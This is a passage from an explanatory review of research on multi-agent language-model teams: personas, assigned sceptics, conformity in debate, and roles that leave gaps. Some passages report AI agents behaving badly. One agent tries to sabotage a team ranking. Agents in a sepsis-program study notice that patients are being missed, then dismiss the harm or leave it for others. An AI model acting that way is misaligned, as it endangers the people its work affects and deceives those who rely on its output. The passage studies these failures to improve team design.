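The researchers use these figures to split a team's shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when told who the expert is, and the leveraging gap is the shortfall that remains. On the moon task, the team's error was about 10 points higher than the expert's, and naming the expert did not reduce that gap. On the sea task, naming the expert reduced the gap by about 1 point out of 10. Not knowing whom to trust therefore explains very little of these failures. Discussion itself doesn't seem to introduce many errors either, since teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone.

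The transcripts suggest that the teams averaged their members' views. In one discussion of the moon task, the expert explained that a heater wasn't very useful because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On the moon and president tasks, teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more had smaller ones. The pattern on the sea task was similar but not significant. Averaging also seems to limit the harm a bad member can do, since teams lost little when one agent tried to sabotage the ranking.

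The expert had even less influence in larger teams. Instructions could restore much of that influence, but only by eliminating most of the discussion. An automatic search for better wording produced a prompt that told the other agents to copy the expert exactly. This reduced the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models, some as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Here the "expert" on each question was a model that had answered it correctly, if any had.

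| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

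In the paper's results, teams that knew which member was the expert beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. These results don't quite support its best-known claim, that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member even when they know who it is. Those percentages compare teams that had not been told who the expert was with the last column of the results. Teams that had been told fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of that column. The column is also much harder to match than any real member, because it is the score a team would get by picking the right model on every question.

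Failing to identify the expert was the larger problem on MATH-500, where naming the expert raised the team's score by 12 points and left a gap of 4 points, and also on GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. Failing to use the expert's knowledge was the larger problem on MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. But naming the expert on these questions also gives away much of the answer, because the researchers chose the expert by checking who was right, which no deployed system could do. Without this help, teams scored slightly below their best single model on four benchmarks and more than ten points below it on the fifth.

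The finding that agents dilute a real expert's knowledge by averaging it with the other agents' views is thus strongest for small models on ranking tasks. Agents that disagree about an item's rank can compromise by placing it somewhere in between, which they can't do with two options on a multiple-choice test.

### A different label or different evidence

In all these experiments, the researchers gave agents different facts or used models with different training. A persona alone doesn't change an agent's facts or training. Suppose the agent playing the cardiologist in the aspirin team receives the report of a large trial that the others haven't seen. If the builder deletes the persona, the agent can still tell the others what the trial found.

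Anthropic also reports that copies of one model, which differ only in their context and the software around them, can make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. A persona is part of an agent's context, so it could make the agents act somewhat less alike, but a sentence about temperament changes that context much less than a document full of new facts.

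A label can still be useful if it shows the team where to find evidence. In another version of the president task, Pappu and colleagues gave each agent private information about one candidate. When the team didn't know who had which information, its error was 66% higher than that of a single agent with all of it. When the researchers told the team, the excess fell to 17%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Telling the team who had which information barely helped on the moon and sea tasks, perhaps because information about one survival item doesn't settle where it ranks among fifteen. A label such as "Agent 2 has the trial report" directs the other agents to evidence, but if all the agents have read the same article, "Agent 2 is a cardiologist" directs them to extra knowledge that Agent 2 doesn't have.

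A team's accuracy can also depend on which agent receives which evidence. Babu and colleagues ran teams of four different models and rotated the private facts among them. Accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 96.6% across these assignments, with the same models and the same rules for guiding discussion. Some of that range may be due to chance, but a weak model that holds a crucial fact might omit it or explain it badly.

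None of these studies varied personas and evidence independently. A direct test would give agents different documents in some teams and the same documents in others, then compare agents with and without personas in each condition. In Homan's similarly designed experiment with human groups, a belief in the value of diversity helped only when members had different information. If agents behave the same way, a persona that encourages them to speak up might help only when they have different documents.

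When agents hold separate evidence, the team may fail to combine it. In HiddenBench, a single agent with all the facts did far better than the team, so it is usually better to give every agent all the documents if they fit in its prompt. On a set of travel-planning tasks that Babu and colleagues generated, however, single agents with all the information averaged 36.6%, while ordinary discussion among agents who each had part of it averaged 49.8%. The single agents may have overlooked facts in the combined material that were easier to notice when an agent had only a few to report.

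Builders often have to divide the evidence anyway, because it won't fit in one prompt or because the agents search different databases. They shouldn't then rely on a sceptic to draw out missing facts. An agent that hasn't seen the trial report can object to the article's claim in general terms, but it can't ask about the bleeding rate if it doesn't know the trial measured one. The agent with the report has to state that rate before voting starts.

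## Assigned critics, task conflict and conformity

If every agent in the aspirin team has read the same article, no agent has information that the others lack. The sceptic can still help by finding mistakes in its teammates' reasoning, such as confusing prevention of a first heart attack with prevention of a second. But it is prompted to object whether or not there is a mistake, so the other agents have to work out which objections to accept.

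### Disagreement in human teams

Three meta-analyses found that teams with more task conflict, or disagreement about the content of the work, do not perform better on average. Management textbooks around 2000 taught that task conflict is mostly good for a team, while relationship conflict, or personal friction, is bad for it. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) pooled 30 studies and found that teams with more of either kind performed worse, to about the same degree. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) pooled 116 studies covering 8,880 groups and found almost no link between task conflict and performance. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun) pooled 268 samples, and its estimate of that link fell between the other two.

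| Meta-analysis | Correlation of performance with task conflict | With relationship conflict |
|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | −0.09 | −0.28 |

By the same conversion as for diversity, a correlation of −0.09 would mean that the more argumentative of two randomly chosen teams did better about 47% of the time. Here too, the correlation varies widely. Yuan and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.48 and 0.30, so the more argumentative team would do better between about 34% and 60% of the time.

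These correlations can't show that disagreement causes failure. Most studies ask members how often they disagree about the work, and a failing team has more to disagree about. The correlations also depend on how researchers measure conflict and performance. Yuan and colleagues found more negative correlations when members rated their own team's performance, and when the study measured conflict and performance at the same time. Studies using one newer questionnaire had correlations 0.29 higher than those using the standard one, a difference about three times the size of the overall average correlation.

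De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict was associated with worse performance in complex work but not in routine work, contrary to the popular claim that it helps when work is complex. Its correlation with team performance was −0.20 for decision-making teams and −0.26 for project teams, but near zero (0.04) for routine production teams. They suggest that a little disagreement makes people think harder, while a lot uses up the attention that complex work needs. The correlation was also less negative in studies where task conflict was weakly linked to personal friction (−0.10) than in studies where the two were strongly linked (−0.35). Agents may have less personal friction, but the correlation was negative even where that link was weak.

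Experiments have found more benefit from dissent. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people made better judgements after hearing a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate has also helped groups pool scattered facts. The dissenter's sincerity seems to matter. In 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a person who really held a minority view with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate, and the real dissenter prompted more original thinking than any of them.

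An agent given a sceptic persona is an assigned devil's advocate. The closest equivalent to a sincere dissenter is an agent that reached a different answer by itself, either by chance or because it runs on a different model.

### The arithmetic of a critic

Suppose one agent drafts an answer, a critic comments on it, and the first agent then keeps or changes the draft. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are right, *r* the share of wrong drafts that the criticism repairs, and *h* the share of right drafts that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

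(1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*

Criticism therefore raises accuracy only if *h* is less than *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The table illustrates this with an invented repair rate of 40%.

| Drafts that are right | Gain from repairs | Most right drafts the critic can spoil without net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 40% |
| 70% | 12 points | 17.1% |
| 85% | 6 points | 7.1% |
| 95% | 2 points | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4 points | 0.4% |

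If 85% of drafts are correct, 15 in every hundred are wrong, and the critic corrects six of those. If it also introduces errors into six of the 85 correct drafts, the team's accuracy stays at 85%.

A critic that helps a weak model can thus start to do harm when the builder switches to a stronger one, even if it repairs and spoils drafts at the same rates as before. To break even when 85% of drafts are right, it has to repair wrong drafts at about six times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, the ratio rises to 19. A stronger model may well be a better critic too, so the outcome depends on whether its judgement of drafts improves as fast as the drafts do. That is hard to check, because a handful of questions can decide the result. On 500 test questions with 95% of the drafts right, the critic would repair 10 of the 25 wrong drafts and would have to spoil fewer than 10 of the other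 475 to improve accuracy.

A sceptic that objects to everything does especially badly in this calculation. Because it objects to right and wrong drafts alike, the author has to rely entirely on its reasons to tell them apart. Suppose the author can't judge those reasons and gives in half the time. Even if giving in on a wrong draft always led to the right answer, accuracy would fall from 85% to 50%.

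### Reviewers with personas

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, tested reviewers with and without personas. In their system, an author agent writes an answer with its reasoning. Reviewers separately accept or reject it, giving their reasons and confidence, and a meta-reviewer either accepts the answer or sends it back with suggestions. In one variant, the prompts gave the reviewers personas, such as conservative or aggressive. The table shows how much those personas changed the system's accuracy, in percentage points.

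| Model | GPQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.3 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −1.7 | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −4.0 | +2.3 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.3 | −2.0 | −0.7 |

Personas lowered accuracy in 11 of the 15 comparisons and raised it in three, for an average loss of about one point. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, but personas lowered accuracy in all ten comparisons on GPQA and GSM8K.

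After reading the reviews, Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. The models' ordinary randomness already made the reviews differ, and the personas added little further variation. Also, when the author was right, aggressive reviewers often made needless criticisms, which confused the meta-reviewer and led to over-correction.

Over-correction convincingly explains the result on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, where GPT-4o mini already scored 98% and reviewers had almost nothing to fix. It is a less complete explanation for GPQA, where four of the five models got more than half the questions wrong and a critic had plenty of room to help. Perhaps the reviewers couldn't tell good answers to hard science questions from bad ones, so a harsher manner led to more objections but few extra fixes. Separate counts of the wrong answers reviewers fixed and the right answers they spoiled would settle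 the matter, but the paper doesn't report them.

One of its worked examples shows what makes an objection useful. The task is to find the weight of the last of four dogs, given that the first weighs 10 pounds. The author correctly worked out that the last dog weighs 22 times as much as the first, but then set the last dog's weight to 10 pounds and concluded that the first weighs 5/11 of a pound. One reviewer pointed out that this contradicted the weight given in the problem, which anyone can check. The other also rejected the answer but wrote only that the calculations contained errors, which gave the author no way to tell whether the objection was sound.

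Wang and colleagues also mixed models on GPQA. With Mixtral 8x22B as author, the team scored 44.0% when Mixtral also did all the reviewing and 46.4%, their best result, when GPT-3.5 did it. But the score fell to 41.7% when Mixtral was the meta-reviewer and GPT-3.5 filled the other two reviewing roles, so the advantage may be noise. If it is real, it would fit the idea that a reviewer with different training raises different objections, even if it is weaker.

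### A sceptic with a veto it could rarely use

*More Debate, Same Evidence*, from August 2026, tested a panel much like the aspirin team on a newer model. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents judged whether a given text supported a claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details, the advocate accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and the domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. Each agent first judged the claim alone, then read the others' arguments and judged it again. The study ran 1,950 claims from six datasets, each in all six speaking orders.

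The table shows the error correlation for each pair of agents, across all datasets and on the two where the sceptic was most independent. WiCE tests claims from Wikipedia, and SciFact tests scientific claims.

| Pair | All six datasets | WiCE | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate and expert | 0.858 | 0.927 | 0.888 |
| Sceptic and expert | 0.645 | 0.405 | 0.532 |
| Sceptic and advocate | 0.516 | 0.288 | 0.375 |

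The advocate's and the expert's errors were so similar that together they counted as little more than one voter. Based on the average of the three pooled correlations, the panel was equivalent to about 1.3 independent voters. The sceptic's errors were clearly less like the others', at least on some of the datasets, but on a set of compound claims, where all four parts had to be supported, the correlation between the sceptic and the advocate was 0.983.

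The program that combined the verdicts made little use of this independence. The sceptic had a veto, but the program applied it only if no two agents agreed, and otherwise adopted the verdict they shared. When three agents each answer "supported" or "not supported", at least two always agree, so the veto could take effect only when an agent abstained. The near-identical advocate and expert could outvote the sceptic every time.

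The panel was already too sceptical, so giving the sceptic more power through an earlier veto would probably have made its most common mistake, rejecting supported claims, more common. On a separate set of 120 claims, the study tried eight versions of the panel's prompts, and the panel got 49 claims wrong under all eight. It rejected 40 of those 49 even though the evidence supported them.

The sceptic's independence may also be less valuable than it looks. Two agents that notice exactly the same things in a text will still make different errors if one requires stronger support before it accepts a claim. The strict one will err by rejecting supported claims and the lenient one by accepting unsupported ones, which lowers their error correlation. The study's other results are consistent with this. The agents' second-round arguments were mostly very close in meaning to what the panel had already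 written in the first. The best rewrite of the sceptic's prompt instructed it not to reject fair paraphrases and to answer "not supported" instead of abstaining when support was missing. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.2%, and all seven extra right answers replaced abstentions. The gain is uncertain, because this rewrite was the best of seven attempts and repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3 points.

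The study has no panel of three plain GPT-5.5 agents for comparison, so the correlations show how alike these three agents were, but not how much the different prompts made them differ.

### How discussion makes agents alike

A persona may change an agent's first answer, but the difference also has to last through the discussion. *The Cost of Consensus*, from May 2026, measured how quickly differences between answers disappear in teams of ten copies of a small model, with no personas or roles. The agents revised their answers twice, each time after seeing the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts awkwardly large numbers into grade-school math problems, and from a set of difficult MMLU subjects.

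In the table, "followed the majority" is how often an agent adopted the most common answer from the previous round. "Lost answers" is the share of questions that at least one agent got right but the team got wrong.

| Model and test | Followed the majority | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Lost answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 73.4% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
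| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 26.5% | 70.0% | 10.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 58.4% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 85.5% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 80.5% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 70.2% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 24.3% |

The researchers' own figures don't support their claim that following the majority, which they call sycophancy, is the strongest predictor of lost answers. On GSM-Hard, Ministral followed the majority least and lost the most answers, while Qwen followed it 73.4% of the time and lost the fewest. Across the six rows, the correlation between following the majority and losing answers is about −0.6. Ministral's trouble with arithmetic looks more like confusion than sycophancy, since its agents dropped right answers 70% of the time and agreed with one another less after debating than after working alone.

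The critic arithmetic also applies here, with the other nine agents as the critics. It implies that revision makes an agent more accurate only while the agent is right less often than *r*/(*r* + *h*). For Qwen on MMLU, that limit is about 59%, and a single agent already scored 57.3%, so the other agents' answers could raise its accuracy very little. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, the limit is about 13%. A single agent scored 24.7%, and the debating team scored lower, at 20.7%.

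Two control conditions help separate the effect of the other agents' answers from the effect of trying again. In one, agents saw reasoning about unrelated problems, and in the other, each agent saw only its own earlier answer. All the teams voted at the end.

| Model and test | Other agents' answers | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
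| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Agents who revised alone did better than debaters in all six cases, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. The set-up may have put debate at a disadvantage, because the program cut each agent's reasoning to about 140 tokens before passing it on, which left little for others to use in checking a calculation. Still, agents conformed at a high rate even when each saw only two others instead of nine, so keeping a team small won't protect a sceptic's different view.

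### Personas in company

Researchers noticed early in this field that agents can lose their personas during discussion. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave groups of five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents different nationalities and had them discuss opinion-poll questions about international relations. Each agent also answered privately before and after the discussion. In debates, 3.12% of messages came from an agent presenting itself as another nationality, even though the prompt told agents to stand firm in their beliefs. The rate was 0.26% when the prompt asked the group to collaborate. Agents who opened a discussion sometimes changed their opinion after learning only who else was taking part.

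Some of this was plain instability. After debates in which one agent started out alone against four, the lone dissenter changed its private opinion 53% of the time, but members of the majority changed theirs 46% of the time. Even when all five agents began with the same opinion, 29% ended with a different one. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so these rates are of historical interest. Asking each agent for its opinion privately before and after a debate, as the experiment did, is still a good way for a builder to find out whether a persona lasts.

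Personas can also change whom agents believe. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, paired agents that started with opposite answers to a hard science question or opposite views on a public issue. They wrote the opening answers and arguments in advance and changed only the persona's gender or race, so any difference in persuasiveness had to come from that label. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

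On average, the most trusted persona in a set persuaded its partner 6.7 percentage points more often than the least trusted. Male and White personas tended to be the least trusted. With GPT-4o, a White persona changed its partner's mind on public issues 66.4% of the time, compared with at least 76% for every other racial persona. Agents also favoured their own group, as people do. A Gemini agent changed its position on a public issue 46.0% of the time when the other agent had the same racial persona, compared with 33.7% across all pairs. This favouritism was weaker on science questions, and in one case it reversed.

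Such a bias can lead a team to the wrong answer. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o agents discuss science questions, with one persona starting from the right answer and the other from a wrong one. In longer discussions, final accuracy was about 10% higher when the Black persona started with the right answer than when the White persona did. A persona's race gives no information about which agent is right, and when GPT-4o worked alone, its accuracy varied by only 3.3 points between racial personas. Adding demographic details to make a team seem realistic may therefore give some agents more influence for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

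### Whether a persona can protect a correct minority view

The main reason to add a sceptic to a team is that it might keep the right answer when every other agent is wrong. Agents that haven't been told to be sceptical do this badly. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no teammate shared it. When the prompt was changed to offer a notional payoff for each correct answer and tell agents to maximise it, they gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

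A stubborn agent keeps its wrong answers as well as its right ones, so a useful persona would have to widen the gap between how often the agent keeps right answers and how often it keeps wrong ones. The science experiment by Li and colleagues allows a rough check, since one agent in each pair began with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The table shows how often an agent kept its answer against a single opponent, with the persona figures averaged over the demographic personas.

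| Model | Kept right answer, no persona | Kept right answer, persona | Kept wrong answer, no persona | Kept wrong answer, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.7% | 23.6% | 11.0% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.1% | 57.9% | 46.4% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.8% | 61.8% | 25.9% | 29.6% |

Personas made Gemini agents give up their answers more easily and DeepSeek agents slightly less easily, whether those answers were right or wrong. In every model, the gap between how often agents gave up wrong answers and how often they gave up right ones shrank by about one to five points, so the agents became slightly worse at telling when to hold firm.

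These numbers are tentative because the paper labels right and wrong answers inconsistently between two of its tables, and the table above assumes that agents without personas keep right answers more often than wrong ones. The Gemini averages leave out two personas whose printed figures don't add up. The prompt told each agent to mirror the knowledge and abilities of, say, a woman or an Asian person, and no persona was designed to be firm, as "a sceptic who doesn't yield to pressure" would be.

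A direct test would place one agent with a right answer among several that share the same wrong answer, and vary only that agent's persona. It would then repeat this with the agent wrong and the majority right. A sceptic persona would pass if it widened the gap between how often the agent keeps a right answer and how often it keeps a wrong one. For comparison, the test should also try a plain instruction instead of a persona, such as "change your answer only if you can name the step where your reasoning fails".

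Even if a lone agent holds firm, it still loses a majority vote unless it persuades someone. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied this with teams of different models, without personas, on puzzles about who is lying. The agents discussed one character at a time. Those that began in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time. Among those that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. These reversals were rare, but they improved the team's final accuracy more than any other kind of change.

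Discussion helped a great deal on these puzzles. The share solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% on the smallest ones, although a supervisor such as GPT-5 broke ties, which may explain some of the gain. Each statement in such a puzzle is either consistent with the others or not, so an agent can check an objection without trusting whoever made it. Wu and colleagues also found that weaker models often failed to follow sound arguments from stronger teammates. A persona might make the sceptic in the aspirin team argue more persistently, but the advocate and the cardiologist must still be able to recognise when it is right.

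## Dividing the work: when roles fit together and when they leave gaps

In nearly all the experiments so far, the team produced one answer, which any of its agents could have given alone. In joint work, each agent contributes only part of the result. Suppose the aspirin team has to write a leaflet for patients, with one agent summarising the trials, another writing the advice and a third preparing a table of doses. Even if each agent does its part well, the leaflet could be dangerous if the advice and the table give different doses. The agents' roles have to fit together, and someone has to do the work that falls between them, such as checking that the doses match.

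### Ten guesses that must add up

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a very simple case of dividing work. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers must add up to a hidden target. They can't talk, see one another's guesses or find out the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

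The prompt recommends binary search, which means guessing the middle of the range that is still possible. This works well for one player. Suppose the target is 87 and ten identical agents all follow the rule, rounding down:

| Round | Each agent guesses | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | too high |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | too low |
| 4 | 9 | 90 | too high |
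| 5 | 7 | 70 | too low |
| 6 | 8 | 80 | too low |

Every agent now believes that 8 is too low and 9 is too high, and no whole number lies between them. If the agents keep adjusting together, the total alternates between 80 and 90. To reach 87, seven agents have to say 9 while three say 8, but identical agents have no way to split into those two groups. Simple programs that follow the search rule exactly generally succeed only when the target is divisible by the number of agents.

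Anything that makes the agents respond differently, including chance, can break the deadlock. In early trials with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, and each extra agent lowered them by about 8%.

The main experiment compared three conditions, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each. In the first, the agents received only the instructions for the game. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

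Personas made the agents more consistently different, so that some regularly guessed higher than their share of the target and others lower. The instruction increased these differences further. But the success rates of the three conditions did not differ significantly. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition:

| Model | No personas | Personas | Personas and instruction |
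|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas alone raised success by 15 points with Gemini and 20 points with Qwen3, more than chance would usually produce. These gains came in a game where agents fail because they are too similar. Agents answering a factual question don't need to differ if they all give the right answer.

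Telling agents to think about the others didn't reliably add to the gain from personas, and in three of the four models success was lower with the instruction than with personas alone. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing, so Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

### Whether the differences served the goal

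Riedl was less interested in how often groups won than in whether they behaved as more than a collection of individuals. The test uses mutual information, *I*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two agents' current guesses, each counted simply as high or low, and let *T* be the pair of guesses they make next. What the current guesses reveal about the next ones has four parts:

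*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *T*) = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *R* + *S*

*U*₁ and *U*₂ are the information that only one agent's guess provides, and *R*, the redundancy, is the information that either guess provides by itself. *S*, the synergy, is the information available only when both guesses are known. Suppose the agents' next move depends on whether their current guesses match. One guess alone doesn't help predict the move, but both together determine it, so all the information is synergy. Short records can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each group's score with scores from shuffled versions of its data.

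With GPT-4.1, 37% of groups without personas showed significant synergy, compared with 44% of groups with personas and only 18% of groups with both personas and the instruction to think about one another. Synergy can therefore arise without useful coordination. Riedl also measured how well three agents' current guesses predict the whole group's next error. After correction for chance, the guesses had predictive value only in groups with the instruction. Riedl concludes that personas make agents differ, but that the differences serve the shared goal only when the agents also think about one another.

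The success rates give this little support. Errors can be predictable too, and the groups that coordinated best by this measure did not win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, though groups with more of both did better. Riedl estimates that the instruction raised success by 3.4 points through its effect on synergy, but the interval just includes zero. Riedl also did not test the instruction without personas, so the instruction alone might have produced the same coordination.

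The diversity of a group's personas did not predict its success (β = 0.067, p = 0.403), and neither did the presence of any particular persona. Another language model scored diversity by rating how similar each pair of personas was. But every group drew its ten personas from the same list of twenty, so the groups were about equally diverse (mean 5.457, standard deviation 0.385), and the test had little chance of detecting an effect. Riedl interprets the result to mean that agents need some stable marker to distinguish them, and that its content hardly matters. If so, giving some agents a short rule such as "round down when unsure" might work as well as giving them all biographies, though the experiment didn't test this.

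### Failures between the roles

In ordinary joint work, a builder usually assigns roles in the prompts rather than waiting for them to emerge. MetaGPT, for example, made one agent an architect and another a tester. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in more than 1,600 transcripts from such systems into three groups: faults in the system's design (about 44%), agents working at cross purposes (32%), and faults in checking the result (24%).

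Agents disobeying their roles accounted for only about 1.5% of the failures. Missing or incomplete checks made up about 8%, incorrect checks 9%, and failures to ask for clarification 7%. So agents seldom abandon their roles, and describing those roles more vividly would address a rare problem. Work that roles cover badly or not at all seems to be a bigger problem. These percentages depend on how the researchers categorized the failures, and most of the systems ran on models that are now old.

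Later work reaches similar conclusions. Anthropic reports that newer agents work together well when they treat one another as tools, but have trouble working as peers without a clear hierarchy. Two studies from late 2026 examine what happens when agents have separate jobs and no one is in charge of the whole task.

### A team in which nobody checked the whole program

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. In each team, a project manager divided a programming task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

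One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so they had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Reaching 95% meant catching 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while the budget would pay for treating only 14.

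With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, with 3 points more misinformation in the team's recommendations than in the single agent's, compared with 12 to 17 points more for the other models. A builder therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well its model behaves alone or how the team did on another task.

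These scores measure a choice between two goals, which isn't quite the same as correctness. For example, a program that treats everyone catches every case of sepsis but is very expensive. The researchers use the single agent's choice as the standard because it shows what the model does when it is given the whole problem. The gap between the team and the single agent matters for reliability because the team reached a different result from the one the same model would have chosen alone.

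Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that noticed the harm argued that it didn't need fixing or that fixing it was someone else's job, and others said nothing.

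Most of the extra roles and communication channels the researchers tested did not reliably help. They tried a shared chat, a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another's work, and review by the manager. They repeated the three kinds of review with reviewers told to consider the safety of the whole system. They also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem, whoever had written the faulty code. None of these changes reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level, though the chat helped on some models.

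Two changes helped more. In one, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. In the other, the manager set out the system's safety requirements in a document before dividing up the work. The table shows average gains over the ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of the sepsis gain statistically explained by whether agents tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

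| Arrangement | Gain, sepsis | Gain, news | Sepsis gain accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |

Only the combination of the document and the lead worked fairly reliably on both tasks. On the news task, it closed about two thirds of the gap. The lead seems to have helped by getting someone to run and repair the program. The document hardly changed how often agents did that, and the researchers infer that it made the coders more cautious in writing their own parts.

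The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good on the sepsis task but weak on the news task, where the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage. Even on sepsis, the researchers assigned the arrangements but only observed the behaviours, so they can't be sure that the behaviours caused the difference. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

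The term may also mislead, because in the classic case several bystanders see an emergency and each waits for another to help, while in these teams usually no agent noticed the harm. Some agent discovered harm in only 27% of the ordinary teams' sepsis runs and 7% of their news runs. A coder who finishes one of eight parts may not yet have a complete program to test, and a team's builder usually wants agents to stay within their assigned tasks. Much of the problem may be that no agent was assigned to run the finished program.

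The results were similar when teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent, and adding a safety document raised them further. Another language model gave these scores. Without these additions, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the newer models.

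### Leaders and stated priorities

A safety lead combines someone in charge, a goal, and the power to act on it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) partly separates these. Its agents each serve a different user and have to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The paper compares these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. The teams are less like a persona team than the nine programmers are, because their users want different things, but they also need someone to decide what comes first.

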